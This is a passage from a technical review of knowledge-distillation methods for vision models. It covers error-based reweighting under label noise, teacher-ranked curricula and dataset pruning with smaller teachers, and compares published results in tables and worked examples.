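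The two methods make different assumptions about why the image is hard. ProfWeight treats a late rise in confidence as a sign that the example needs more capacity than the student has, or that its label is doubtful. DEDIER assumes that the example is rare and correctly labelled, and that the student could learn it if the shortcut didn't work so well on other examples. Sagawa and colleagues' results support DEDIER's assumption for larger networks. Their ordinary network had enough capacity to fit the smallest group, since it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, but it still got 40% of the worst group wrong in testing.

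The best choice also depends on where the student will be used. If 95% of new images follow the pattern, using the background does little harm on average, and an engineer might reasonably prefer ProfWeight. In the Waterbirds test set, though, half of each type of bird appears on each background.

### Mislabelled examples

The readout can't distinguish a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" from a rare example. If a tenth of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, about 456 images of birds on their usual background would appear to be rare examples, compared with 216 correctly labelled images that really are. The other 24 rare images would have wrong labels that match their backgrounds, so a readout that relied on the background would predict those labels and the images would get no extra weight.

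Wrong labels can ruin methods that give extra weight to errors. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested Just Train Twice on Waterbirds with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped. Worst-group accuracy fell from 84.6% to 56.5%, 6.0% and 2.7% respectively. Average accuracy at the highest noise level was 10.7%, far worse than guessing, so the model had mostly learned to give the wrong answer. This can happen because, if 20% of the labels are wrong and those examples each get a weight of 50 while the others get 1, the wrong labels have a total weight of 10, against 0.8 for the rest.

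DEDIER should be safer because, without the label loss, its student learns from the teacher's answer. If the teacher recognises the mislabelled landbird, a large weight reinforces the right answer, and the main drawback is that rare birds get less attention. The student loses this protection if the teacher has also learned the wrong labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, found that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% with 30% label noise, so a teacher trained with Group DRO on noisy labels would be unreliable. They also point out that the original dataset contains some mislabelled images, which suggests that DEDIER can tolerate a few, but Tiwari and colleagues didn't test it with added label noise.

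Other methods set the weights without using errors. Jo and colleagues give more weight to training images that resemble validation images with the same label from the rare groups. This kept worst-group accuracy at 85.3% with 30% noise. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) sets the weights using a small set of examples with group labels. It gave nearly all mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero. A less demanding safeguard for DEDIER would be to raise an example's weight only when the teacher's prediction matches its label.

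### Using uncertainty instead of confident errors

Oh and colleagues instead give extra weight to examples that a first model is uncertain about. They train that model to resist memorising wrong labels. With 30% label noise, their method reached 81.8% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. A model that uses both the bird and the background should be uncertain about a waterbird on land, because the two cues disagree, while a readout that uses only the background should be confident and wrong. The choice between looking for uncertainty and looking for confident errors therefore depends on what the scoring model has learned.

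Fasth and Singh (2025), in *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits*, replace DEDIER's margin with an estimate of uncertainty. A Laplace approximation treats a classifier's parameters as uncertain and describes their plausible values with a normal distribution. Fasth and Singh sample many possible outputs from the readout, average the resulting probabilities and compute their entropy H. The weight is

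$$w = e^{\beta H^{\alpha}}$$

They present this as a more robust way to find difficult examples, but it reverses which errors get the most weight. With α and β both set to 1 for illustration, two wrong predictions over three classes would compare as follows:

| Readout's probabilities | DEDIER's weight | Entropy-based weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

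The new formula also ignores the label, so it gives extra weight to uncertain predictions even when they are correct. Another problem is that the published estimate of uncertainty uses the covariance of the readout's input features, where a standard Laplace approximation would use the inverse of a similar matrix. This makes the estimated uncertainty greatest in the directions in which the training data vary most, which are usually the ones the readout has learned best.

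Fasth and Singh tested the method on MultiNLI with BERT as the teacher and DistilBERT as the student. The student reached 83.5% accuracy with a readout on its third layer and 83.2% with one on its last, compared with 84.5% for the teacher. They describe this as a small improvement on DEDIER, but the other student they list, apparently trained with DEDIER, reached 83.0% with a teacher at 84.1%, so it trailed its teacher by almost the same amount. Their description of the method is also inconsistent, since the text places the readout on the student but the algorithm uses the teacher's features. They report no worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear whether the student relied any less on words such as "never".

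## Teacher-ranked curricula: easy examples first or hard examples first

ProfWeight and SRatio give each example a weight that stays fixed while the student trains, whereas a curriculum changes the weights over time. Training usually starts with only the easiest examples and adds harder ones until all are included, so each weight starts at zero or one and ends at one.

*Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (Weinshall, Cohen and Amir, 2018) introduced curriculum by transfer, in which a large pretrained network ranks the examples for a smaller student.

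### Ranking and pacing

To rank a set of images, Weinshall and colleagues run them through a network already trained on another dataset, usually ImageNet. They then train a simple classifier on the activations of the layer before the output. The more confident this classifier is, the easier they consider the image. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, add a pacing function, which sets how many examples are available at each training step:

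1. Sort the examples from easiest to hardest.
2. Look up the number of examples available at the current step.
3. Draw a batch at random from that many of the easiest examples, keeping the classes balanced.
4. Update the student and return to step 2.

Their main pacing function grows exponentially in stages:

$$g(i) = N \cdot \min\big(s \cdot c^{\lfloor i/k \rfloor},\, 1\big)$$

where i is the training step, N is the number of examples, s is the starting share, c is the growth factor and k is the length of a stage. With 2,500 images, a starting share of 10%, a growth factor of 2 and stages of 100 steps, the student draws from 250 images, then 500, 1,000 and 2,000, and from all 2,500 after step 400.

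This schedule changes how often the student trains on each image, as well as the order. With batches of 100, the student trains on each of the 250 easiest images about 75 times in the first 400 steps and on none of the 500 hardest. Ordinary training would use every image about 16 times in those steps. Both studies therefore include two controls with the same pacing function, one with a random ranking and one with the hardest examples first.

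### Faster starts and better final models

The table shows separately the two possible benefits of easy-first training over ordinary training. The small mammals are five classes from CIFAR-100, with 2,500 training images in total.

| Study | Student | Data | Faster start | Better final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weinshall and colleagues | 1,208,101 parameters | Small mammals | Yes | No |
| Weinshall and colleagues | 4,557 parameters | Small mammals | Yes | Yes |
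| Hacohen and Weinshall | 1,208,101 parameters | Small mammals | Yes | Yes |
| Hacohen and Weinshall | Same design | CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes |
| Hacohen and Weinshall | Same design | CIFAR-100 | Yes | Yes, by more than on CIFAR-10 |
| Hacohen and Weinshall | Same design | Seven ImageNet cat classes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacohen and Weinshall | VGG, a larger network | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Yes | Yes, but by less |

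In the 2018 experiments, the final model improved only when the task was hard for the student, because either the student was tiny or the classes were similar. This fits the idea that small students have the most to gain. But the first and third rows show different results for the same network and images. The 2018 run used the Adam optimiser and a low learning rate, while the 2019 runs used stochastic gradient descent with a tuned learning rate, so training settings may matter as much as the student's size.

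Hacohen and Weinshall also warn that the 2018 results could be an artefact of the learning rate, which their predecessors hadn't tuned. Drawing from a small set of easy examples has much the same effect as raising the learning rate, so a curriculum can look good only because the original rate was too low. They tuned the rate separately for each condition and tried about as many combinations of settings for ordinary training as for the curricula. On the small mammals, over 50 runs, easy-first training still outperformed ordinary training, and random order did about as well as ordinary training.

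Two variations suggest that the student needs little from the teacher. Ranking the images with the student's own network, after one round of ordinary training, worked about as well as ranking them with a large pretrained one. A simpler pacing function also worked about as well. It starts with a fixed share of easy images, then switches to the full dataset and ignores the rest of the ranking. However, ranking by the student's current loss, as in self-paced learning, lowered accuracy.

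### Easy for the final model, hard for the current one

Weinshall and Amir (2018), in *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, distinguish an example's global difficulty, which is the best possible model's loss on it, from its local difficulty, which is the current student's loss on it. For linear regression, they prove that a training step on a globally easier example brings the student closer, on average, to the best model. Among examples of equal global difficulty, locally harder ones bring it closer, provided the steps are small and the data meet some conditions.

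Both can be true, as in a model with one parameter, w, that predicts w for every example. Four examples have labels of 5, 9, 11 and 15, so the best value of w under squared loss is their average, 10. Suppose w is currently 6 and each step moves it a fifth of the way towards the label of the example used. Progress is the reduction in the squared distance between w and 10, which starts at 16.

| Label | Final model's loss | Current loss | New w | Progress |
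|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 25 | 7.0 | 7.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 6.6 | 4.44 |
| 15 | 25 | 81 | 7.8 | 11.16 |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 5.8 | −1.64 |

The two globally easy examples produce average progress of 5.72, compared with 4.76 for the two hard ones. Within each pair, the example with the higher current loss produces more progress. The hard example with label 15 produces the most, but the other hard example moves the student in the wrong direction.

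RHO-LOSS combines the two kinds of difficulty in the same way, by subtracting a reference model's loss from the student's. Here the differences between current and final loss are 24, 8, 56 and −24, so sorting the four examples by difference gives the same order as sorting them by progress. Current loss alone can be a bad guide. For example, once w reaches 10, the label of 15 has one of the highest losses, but training on it moves the student one unit away from the best value.

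Weinshall and Amir use this distinction to explain why self-paced learning, which favours easy examples, and boosting, which favours hard ones, can both work. If many labels are wrong, examples that are hard for the current student tend to be hard for the best model too, so avoiding them helps. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, favouring examples that are hard for the current student should work better.

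Weinshall and Amir prove similar results for the hinge loss, which support-vector machines use, but with more conditions. The guarantee that easier examples help more holds only when the angle θ between the student's weights and the best ones is below 90°, and only for examples whose final loss exceeds 1 − cos θ. Early in training, θ is close to 90° and this threshold is close to 1, so the guarantee covers few examples beyond those that even the best classifier gets wrong, which have a hinge loss above 1. It covers most examples only later, when θ is small. Weinshall and Amir write, however, that it covers almost all examples with a non-zero loss early in training.

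The regression result doesn't fully justify a curriculum either. In the one-parameter model, average progress is

$$4\eta(1-\eta)\lambda^2 - 4\eta^2\Psi^2$$

where η is the learning rate (0.1 in the example), λ is the student's distance from the best value and Ψ² is the final model's loss on the example. The second term, the cost of difficulty, doesn't shrink as the student improves. When w is 9, the easy pair still produces progress of 0.32, while the hard pair sets the student back by 0.64. Easy examples therefore matter most near the end, which is when a curriculum brings in the hard ones. Lowering the learning rate also solves the problem, since a rate ten times lower cuts the cost of difficulty a hundredfold and the first term only about ninefold.

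These losses are also convex, so ordinary training eventually reaches the same best model. The theorems therefore apply only to the speed of training and can't explain a better final model. For deep networks, Weinshall and colleagues found that gradients from easy examples point in a more consistent direction early in training, which they suggest may help a student escape poor solutions.

Hacohen and Weinshall offer another argument, based on the average of exp(−loss), which for cross-entropy is the student's confidence in the labels. Sampling easy examples more often adds a term that measures how closely the student's confidence follows the sampling probabilities. If the same parameters maximise both the original average and the added term, the best solution stays the same and its advantage over the alternatives grows. But a student too small to fit every example may well have a different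 best solution for the easy examples than for the whole dataset.

### When Do Curricula Work?

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) ran the largest test of curricula, training more than 25,000 image classifiers for *When Do Curricula Work?* They scored each image by how well networks that hadn't trained on it predicted its label. They combined 180 pacing functions with three orders (easy first, hard first and random) and trained a ResNet-50 three times with each combination.

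With so many combinations, the best one will look good by luck. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, averages of three runs have one of 0.17, and the best of 180 such averages should beat the true mean by nearly half a point even if the pacing makes no difference. Wu and colleagues therefore also ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three, and used the best group's average as a baseline.

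No curriculum significantly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 over the fairer baseline after 35,200 steps, or about 100 passes through the data. Many seemed to help when compared with the plain average of the ordinary runs instead. The order of examples made no visible difference, and the best average on CIFAR-10 came from a random order.

The first exception was very short training. Easy-first training beat ordinary training at 1,760 steps (about five passes through the data) and at 352 steps (about one), while hard-first training did not. At 352 steps, a growing dataset in random order also helped, so part of that gain came from repeating a small set of images rather than from choosing easy ones.

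The other exception was training with wrong labels. When Wu and colleagues randomised 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, easy-first training did best by a large margin at every noise level. But at 20% and 60%, the best schedules in effect never used the mislabelled images, which is possible because some pacing functions don't reach the full dataset before training ends. The benefit there came from excluding those images, and giving them a fixed weight of zero would have had the same effect. *CurBench*, a benchmark of curriculum methods, also found larger gains with noisy labels than in standard training, with an edge for methods that use a teacher.

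Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on larger photographs of food, including a set with naturally noisy labels. They caution against applying their conclusions to other tasks and training regimes. A ResNet-50 is about 5,000 times the size of the smallest student in the 2018 experiments, so their results don't rule out a benefit for students that small.

### Order, data size and learning rate

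Most training schedules lower the learning rate over time, so examples that arrive late have less influence. Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, tested how much this matters. They divided CIFAR-10 into five equal groups by difficulty and added one group every 20 epochs. In one version the learning rate fell smoothly over all 100 epochs, and in the other it restarted whenever a new group arrived. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

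| Training | ResNet-18, smooth | ResNet-18, restarts | VGG-16, smooth | VGG-16, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data throughout | 89.20 | 88.30 | 89.57 | 89.48 |
| Growing data, random order | 84.44 | 87.30 | 88.05 | 89.01 |
| Growing data, easy first | 86.13 | 87.53 | 87.86 | 88.75 |
| Growing data, hard first | 79.94 | 86.43 | 87.18 | 88.64 |

With the smooth schedule, the learning rate has fallen to about a tenth of its initial value when training reaches the last group. Under this schedule, easy-first training beats hard-first by 6.2 points on ResNet-18. With restarts, the difference drops to 1.1 points, so most of the apparent effect of order came from the learning rate. Easy-first and random order differ by at most 0.3 points on both networks, and no curriculum beats using all the data throughout.

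The curriculum did help early on. After the first 20 epochs, a ResNet-18 trained on the easiest fifth of the images had reached 69.8%, compared with 61.1% for a random fifth and 40.1% for the hardest fifth. The comparison students were also limited to a fifth of the images, so these figures do not show a lead over ordinary training. The easy-first student scored higher than the random-order student on the easiest fifth of the test images (98.2% against 88.6%) but lower on the hardest fifth (28.7% against 35.2%), where it was still slightly behind at the end of training.

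Kommalage and colleagues rank images by multiplying one minus the teacher's confidence by a measure of how concentrated the remaining probability is on particular wrong classes. An image therefore scores zero, the easiest possible score, if the teacher gives all ten classes equal probability. The researchers intended this to keep corrupted images from counting as hard, but some of those images may enter the curriculum first as a result.

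Order can still matter when the amount of data and the learning rate are fixed. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) describes an experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs placed next to either a black square (easy) or a distracting image (hard). Every student saw the same images once, half of them easy, at a constant learning rate. The best schedule used easy images for the first 35% of the data, then all the hard ones, then the remaining easy ones, and it beat both easy-first and hard-first training. This agrees with the regression formula, in which easy examples are especially useful near the end if the learning rate doesn't fall. However, the experiment defined difficulty by what was next to the photograph rather than by a teacher's judgement.

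*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) also separates the effect of order from that of total exposure. Shifting gradually from easy to hard examples gave better results on hard examples than a constant mixture with the same total exposure, although the overall averages were similar. Going from hard to easy often did harm. Someone who cares about hard cases might therefore want an easy-to-hard curriculum even when it doesn't improve average accuracy.

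Evidence for small students is still limited. Sadasivan and Dasgupta (2021), in *Statistical Measures For Defining Curriculum Scoring Function*, tested networks that included the eight-layer design from the 2019 experiments and fully connected networks with one hidden layer. They ranked images by how much their pixel values varied, without a teacher, and improved on ordinary training by about one percentage point on average over nine combinations of network and dataset. They started with high-variation images on CIFAR-10 and low-variation ones on MNIST. Because they chose these orders by trying both on each dataset and using the better one, some of the gain may come from having two attempts.

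A separate experiment ranked examples at every epoch by how directly each one's gradient pointed towards the parameters of an already trained network. On the small mammals, a small fully connected network needed 1,896 steps to match the accuracy that ordinary training reached after 4,900. Using the same examples but reversing the order of the batches within each epoch made the student learn more slowly. A well-informed order can evidently speed up learning, but this one requires a fully trained version of the student before training starts.

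Very small language models have shown no comparable benefit. In *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026), the differences between easy-first, hard-first and random order for models of depth four were within the variation between runs, whether the learning rate was falling or constant. According to *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), curriculum experiments also rarely separate the effect of the examples from that of the optimiser's momentum, a running average of past gradients that carries over from one stage to the next.

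## Which examples to keep when distilling from a reduced dataset

A curriculum usually gives the student every example eventually, whereas pruning a dataset removes some permanently. Pruning saves storage and computation, and in distillation it also avoids running the teacher on the dropped examples. Which examples to keep depends heavily on the data budget, the number or share of examples the student may use.

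### Why a small budget favours easy examples

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, work out this dependence for the perceptron, a very simple classifier. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. A teacher perceptron with weights T labels a set of random inputs, and a student perceptron of the same size learns from them. The difficulty score is the margin

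$$m_i = y_i\,(T \cdot x_i)$$

which measures how far example i lies from the teacher's boundary between the two classes. Examples with large margins are easy and those with small margins are hard. Sorscher and colleagues keep a fraction of the examples, chosen by margin, and train a new student on them.

If the original dataset is small compared with the number of weights, keeping the hardest examples gives a higher test error than keeping random ones, and keeping the easiest works better. If the dataset is large, keeping the hardest examples works best.

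A rough calculation shows why. Suppose T has length one and every input is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.

| Examples | Average margin | Test error of a crude student trained on them | Share that a nearly perfect student gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 2.06 | 14% | 0% |
| Random | 0.80 | 29% | 2.8% |
| Hardest tenth | 0.06 | 48% | 25% |

The crude student, which has as many examples as weights, multiplies each example by its label and uses the average as its weights. Each example has one component along the teacher's weight vector T, which determines the label, and N − 1 others that are noise. Easy examples have a larger component along T, so the student's weights point closer to T. In the hardest tenth, that component is so small relative to the noise that the student does little better than guessing.

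The last column is for a student whose weights are 5° from T. It classifies nearly all of the easiest tenth of the examples correctly, so it can learn little more from them. But it gets a quarter of the hardest tenth wrong, and those errors show which way its weights still need to turn.

The theory also predicts that error is inversely proportional to the number of examples when they are chosen at random, but that keeping only the hardest examples, and a smaller share of the dataset as it grows, can make error fall exponentially with the number kept. This requires accurate scores. If the scoring perceptron's weights are 10° away from T, it disagrees with the teacher on only 5.6% of inputs, yet keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20°, the limit is 46%.

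In this theory, the student can represent the teacher exactly and every label is correct, so easy examples help only because a small dataset leaves the student's weights poorly determined. Easy examples might help for another reason when the student has too little capacity to represent the teacher, and experiments on small language models test that possibility more directly.

Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from easy to hard examples when they trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10. They measured difficulty with EL2N, the average prediction error of several briefly trained networks. On ImageNet, training on about 80% of the images roughly matched training on all of them. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match fine-tuning on the whole set, perhaps because it had already learned what it could learn from easy examples.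 Selecting images by any of the difficulty scores tested on ImageNet made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy until the researchers partly rebalanced the classes.

### Smaller teachers for smaller datasets

The data budget also affects which teacher works best. In *Distilling the Knowledge in Data Pruning*, Ben Baruch, Botach and colleagues (2025) trained students on part of a dataset with soft labels from a teacher trained on all of it. With a random 10% of CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy from 39.8% to 56.8%, even though the teacher and student had the same design. They also prove, for linear regression, that a teacher trained on more data than the student reduces the student's systematic error.

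A further experiment used six teachers, with accuracies from 69.9% to 75.9%, to train two small residual networks. With small budgets, larger teachers produced worse students, and teachers smaller than the student sometimes worked best. The pattern held at different distillation temperatures.

Park, Yeom and Lee (2026) studied the effect in more detail in *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers*. They used a ResNet-18 student and ResNet-34 teachers of different widths, where width is the number of channels in the first layers. The student's loss weighted the ordinary labels and the teacher's soft labels equally. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100 after random pruning, in per cent, with student accuracies averaged over ten runs.

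| Teacher width | Teacher, training images | Teacher, test images | Student, all data | Student, 50% dropped | Student, 90% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.98 | 80.95 | 79.35 | 72.50 | 44.81 |
| 64 | 99.97 | 79.71 | 79.73 | 73.16 | 46.93 |
| 32 | 99.98 | 77.87 | 79.80 | 74.40 | 47.84 |
| 16 | 99.30 | 73.17 | 78.65 | 75.08 | 54.10 |
| 8 | 91.87 | 67.44 | 75.42 | 73.54 | 62.49 |
| 4 | 65.57 | 57.28 | 72.14 | 68.53 | 59.33 |

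With 90% of the images dropped, the width-8 teacher beat the width-64 teacher by 15.6 points, although it has about 63 times fewer parameters and is 12 points less accurate. The width-8 teacher is also far smaller than the student, so a better match between teacher and student size can't explain the result.

The teachers' training accuracy suggests another explanation. The student trains on images the teacher has already trained on, and the wide teachers fit those images almost perfectly, so their soft labels are close to ordinary labels and contain little information about the dropped images. The width-8 teacher still makes errors on its training images, so its soft labels should be more informative. Having the large teacher label images it hasn't trained on would test this. Ben Baruch and colleagues trained the teacher and student on separate images in one experiment, and distillation improved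 accuracy by 14.5 points, but they didn't compare teachers of different sizes there.

Training length may also matter. Park and colleagues list 240 passes through the data for their students. If they used 240 passes at every budget, a student with a tenth of the images also got a tenth of the training steps. Sorscher and colleagues often got better results from a pruned dataset when they kept the number of steps the same as for the full dataset. Some of the small teacher's advantage could therefore come from its soft labels being quicker to learn from.

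A longer schedule doesn't remove the effect entirely, though. In *Distill on a Diet*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same number of training steps at every data budget. On a random 10% of ImageNet, their ResNet-50 student reached 66.3% with a ResNet-50 teacher, but only 58.4% to 58.6% with three larger ones. On a random 70%, the results with all four teachers were within 0.3 points of each other. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because they trained the ResNet-50 teacher themselves and downloaded the others.

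### Separating the ranking from the scores

To find out what makes the small teacher's output useful, Park and colleagues split it into two parts. One is the ranking of the classes from most to least likely. The other is the list of scores, from highest to lowest, without the class names. They then combined the ranking from one teacher with the scores from the other. For a photograph of an apple, the scores before conversion to probabilities might be:

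| Output | Apple | Pear | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large teacher | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Small teacher | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Large teacher's ranking, small teacher's scores | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Small teacher's ranking, large teacher's scores | 10 | 2 | 1 |

With teachers of width 64 and 8, the students reached these accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Ranking from | Scores from | 10% dropped | 90% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
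| Large teacher | Large teacher | 78.82% | 46.93% |
| Large teacher | Small teacher | 78.62% | 55.11% |
| Small teacher | Large teacher | 78.97% | 50.75% |
| Small teacher | Small teacher | 75.33% | 62.49% |

The teacher's scores and its ranking both help when data are scarce. With the small teacher, the scores added 8.2 points and the ranking added 3.8, but using both added 15.6, more than the sum. With a width-4 teacher, the separate gains were 8.8 and 8.7 points, and the combined gain was 12.5, less than the sum. The effect of each part depends on the other and on the teacher, so it makes little sense to credit either with a fixed share of the gain.

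The width-8 teacher misclassifies about 8% of its training images, so the swap sometimes changes which class the student learns as most likely, as well as the order of the others.

Changing the temperature is a simpler way to soften the large teacher's output, but its students still scored lower. With the best temperature for each teacher, students reached 47.3% with the large one and 63.7% with the small one. A temperature can't change the ranking or soften different images by different amounts.

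### From hard to medium to easy

Park and colleagues also tested which examples to keep, measuring difficulty as one minus the small teacher's confidence in the label. Hard examples worked best when the student kept most of the data, medium ones at intermediate budgets and easy ones at the smallest. They turned this into a schedule:

| Share dropped | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Medium | Hard |
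| 50% | Medium | Medium |
| 70% | Medium | Medium |
| 80% | Easy | Medium |
| 90% | Easy | Medium to easy |

The schedule for ImageNet keeps harder examples because ImageNet has more images per class. Dropping 90% of ImageNet leaves about 120 images per class, as many as CIFAR-100 has after dropping about three quarters. The number of examples left per class is therefore probably a better guide to which examples to keep than the percentage dropped.

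Keeping the hardest examples can work far worse than random selection when most of the dataset is dropped. When Park and colleagues dropped 10% of CIFAR-100, keeping the hardest images by EL2N gave 79.1% accuracy, slightly above the 78.8% for random selection. When they dropped 90%, it gave 16.4%, against 46.9% for random selection.

Wrong and ambiguous labels probably contribute to this collapse, in addition to the effect in the perceptron theory. Ben Baruch and colleagues looked at the ten CIFAR-100 images that one difficulty score ranked highest, and the class was hard to determine in most of them. When an engineer keeps only the hardest examples, a smaller subset contains a larger proportion of such images. Relying more on the teacher can limit the damage. With the hardest 10% of CIFAR-100, training on soft labels alone was more than eight points better than weighting soft and ordinary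 labels equally. With the hardest 70%, equal weighting was better by more than one point.

### Selecting for difficulty and diversity

Easy examples can be redundant, since fifty nearly identical apples teach little more than one. Park and colleagues' selection method, DVA (difficulty- and volume-aware selection), therefore chooses examples of suitable difficulty for which the small teacher's outputs differ. For each class, it works as follows:

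1. Rank the training images by the small teacher's confidence in the label.
2. Keep a window of easy, medium or hard images according to the schedule. When dropping 90% of CIFAR-100, this window contains the 100 easiest of the 500 images.
3. Subtract the class average from the small teacher's probabilities for each image, and find the main directions in which the results vary. For apples, one direction might separate those that resemble pears from those that resemble peppers.
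4. Describe each image by a vector a of its positions along these directions, with more weight on directions that vary more.
5. Add images one at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the volume covered by the selection, until the budget runs out.

The student then learns from the selected images with the original large teacher. In the last step, the gain from adding image i is

$$\Delta_i = \log\big(1 + a_i^\top G^{-1} a_i\big), \qquad G = 0.001\,I + \sum_{j \in M} a_j a_j^\top$$

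where M is the set of images selected so far and I is the identity matrix. Suppose M contains one image, at position (1, 0). A second image at the same position has a gain of 0.69, while one at (0, 1) has a gain of 6.9, so the method prefers the one that is different.

The table compares students of the large teacher on CIFAR-100. "Medium difficulty" comes from *Medium-Difficulty Samples Constitute Smoothed Decision Boundary for Knowledge Distillation on Pruned Datasets* (2025), which argues that a student with limited capacity can't reproduce the teacher's boundary precisely enough to make good use of the hardest examples. The method ranks images by the large teacher's loss. DUAL favours difficult images whose predictions fluctuate during training, so it needs records from a training run. IF-Beta is the method of Wu and colleagues, described below.

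| Selection | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | 70% dropped | 90% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.69% | 73.16% | 67.07% | 46.93% |
| Hardest by EL2N | 77.21% | 70.23% | 50.85% | 16.44% |
| Medium difficulty | 76.34% | 73.11% | 67.17% | 48.10% |
| IF-Beta | 76.93% | 71.21% | 64.62% | 48.99% |
| Random within DVA's window | 76.78% | 74.31% | 68.09% | 53.02% |
| DVA | 77.43% | 74.62% | 69.09% | 53.76% |
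| DUAL | 77.99% | 75.44% | 70.47% | 55.56% |

DVA beat the other methods that don't need training records, but DUAL beat DVA. At the smallest budget, the difficulty window accounted for 6.1 points of DVA's 6.8-point gain over random selection, and diversity accounted for the other 0.7.

DVA's accuracy depends heavily on which model scores the images. When Park and colleagues used the large teacher for scoring as well, accuracy at the smallest budget fell to 36.0%, 11 points worse than random selection. Almost all of the drop came from the difficulty window, since accuracy was 53.7% when the small teacher was used to set the window and the large one to measure diversity. The large teacher has nearly memorised its training set, so the images it scores as easiest may be those with the least informative soft labels. Using scores from the same large network after only 20 passes of training raised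 accuracy to 53.5%, which suggests that the problem is memorisation rather than size.

Choosing a better teacher for distillation helped more than choosing better images. With the width-8 teacher and 90% of CIFAR-100 dropped, DVA reached 62.58% and random selection 62.49%, so selection made almost no difference. DVA still added 1.8 points in a similar test on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and 2.6 points with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100. An engineer who can choose the teacher should therefore probably do that before selecting images.

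The schedule seems to come from the same CIFAR-100 experiments that Park and colleagues used to evaluate DVA, which could inflate those results. Tests with the same schedule on other data and students are more convincing. With the large teacher and 90% of the images dropped, DVA beat random selection by 3.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The images chosen for the CIFAR-100 experiments also worked for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, which reached 29.7% with them and 24.4% with random ones.

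### Learning which difficulty to favour

Instead of fixing a schedule by hand, IF-Beta learns which difficulties to favour at each budget. Its difficulty score doesn't use the teacher's confidence, because Wu and colleagues found that an overfitted teacher has a low loss on easy and hard examples alike. They fine-tune the teacher briefly on validation data and then compute, for each training example,

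$$s_i = g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

where g is the gradient of the teacher's loss on the example and H describes how sharply the validation loss curves in each direction. A large value means that the example would still change the teacher a lot. These scores matched difficulty rankings from full training records much better than the teacher's loss did.

IF-Beta then replaces the scores with ranks r from 0 (hardest) to 1 (easiest), and selects examples with probabilities proportional to

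$$r^{\tau\mu}(1-r)^{\tau(1-\mu)}$$

This is a Beta distribution that peaks at μ, and τ controls how narrow it is. If μ is 0.7 and τ is 4, an example with rank 0.7 is about 62 times as likely to be drawn as one with rank 0.1, but only 1.4 times as likely as one with rank 0.5.

To choose μ and τ, the method draws a subset, trains a single linear layer on the teacher's frozen features as a stand-in for the student, and measures the loss on validation data. The whole selection therefore takes less computation than four passes of ordinary training, whereas Ghose and Ravindran's search for decision trees, which also uses Beta distributions, trains thousands of complete students. However, the best subset for a linear layer with the teacher's features may not be the best one for a small network that has to learn its own features.

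With a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student on CIFAR-100, the results were:

| Share dropped | Random | Medium difficulty | DUAL | IF-Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.76% | 79.14% | 79.39% | 79.53% |
| 50% | 75.42% | 75.80% | 77.31% | 79.10% |
| 70% | 72.31% | 71.97% | 74.32% | 75.60% |
| 90% | 58.13% | 58.91% | 63.27% | 64.11% |

Distillation on the full dataset gave 79.38%, and dropping 10% of the data gave 79.53%, a difference well within the variation between runs. In their appendix, Wu and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 79.53% to dropping 90% of the data.

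The ImageNet result is stronger. A student trained on the half of the images chosen by IF-Beta reached 74.0%, compared with 73.5% for the full set and 72.7% for a random half. All three students trained for the same number of steps, so those with half the data saw each image twice as often. This repetition doesn't explain the gain, because the student trained on the random half had it too and scored below the full set. Unlike random selection, IF-Beta needs labelled validation data to choose its examples.

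Park and colleagues obtained much worse results with IF-Beta. On CIFAR-100, it scored about two points below random selection with 50% and 70% of the images dropped, whereas Wu and colleagues found it more than three points above. The two groups used different teachers and very different training lengths. With 90% of the images dropped, Wu and colleagues' students made about 2,000 passes through the remaining images, and Park and colleagues' made 240. So a selection rule that works well with one teacher and training schedule may not work with another.

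The results for random selection also conflict. Ben Baruch and colleagues found that, with distillation and a small budget, random selection did at least as well as nearly every other method, including DUAL. In both 2026 studies, DUAL was clearly better than random selection, by five to nine points at the smallest budget. Keeping only the hardest examples did badly at small budgets in all three studies.

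### Mixtures without a teacher

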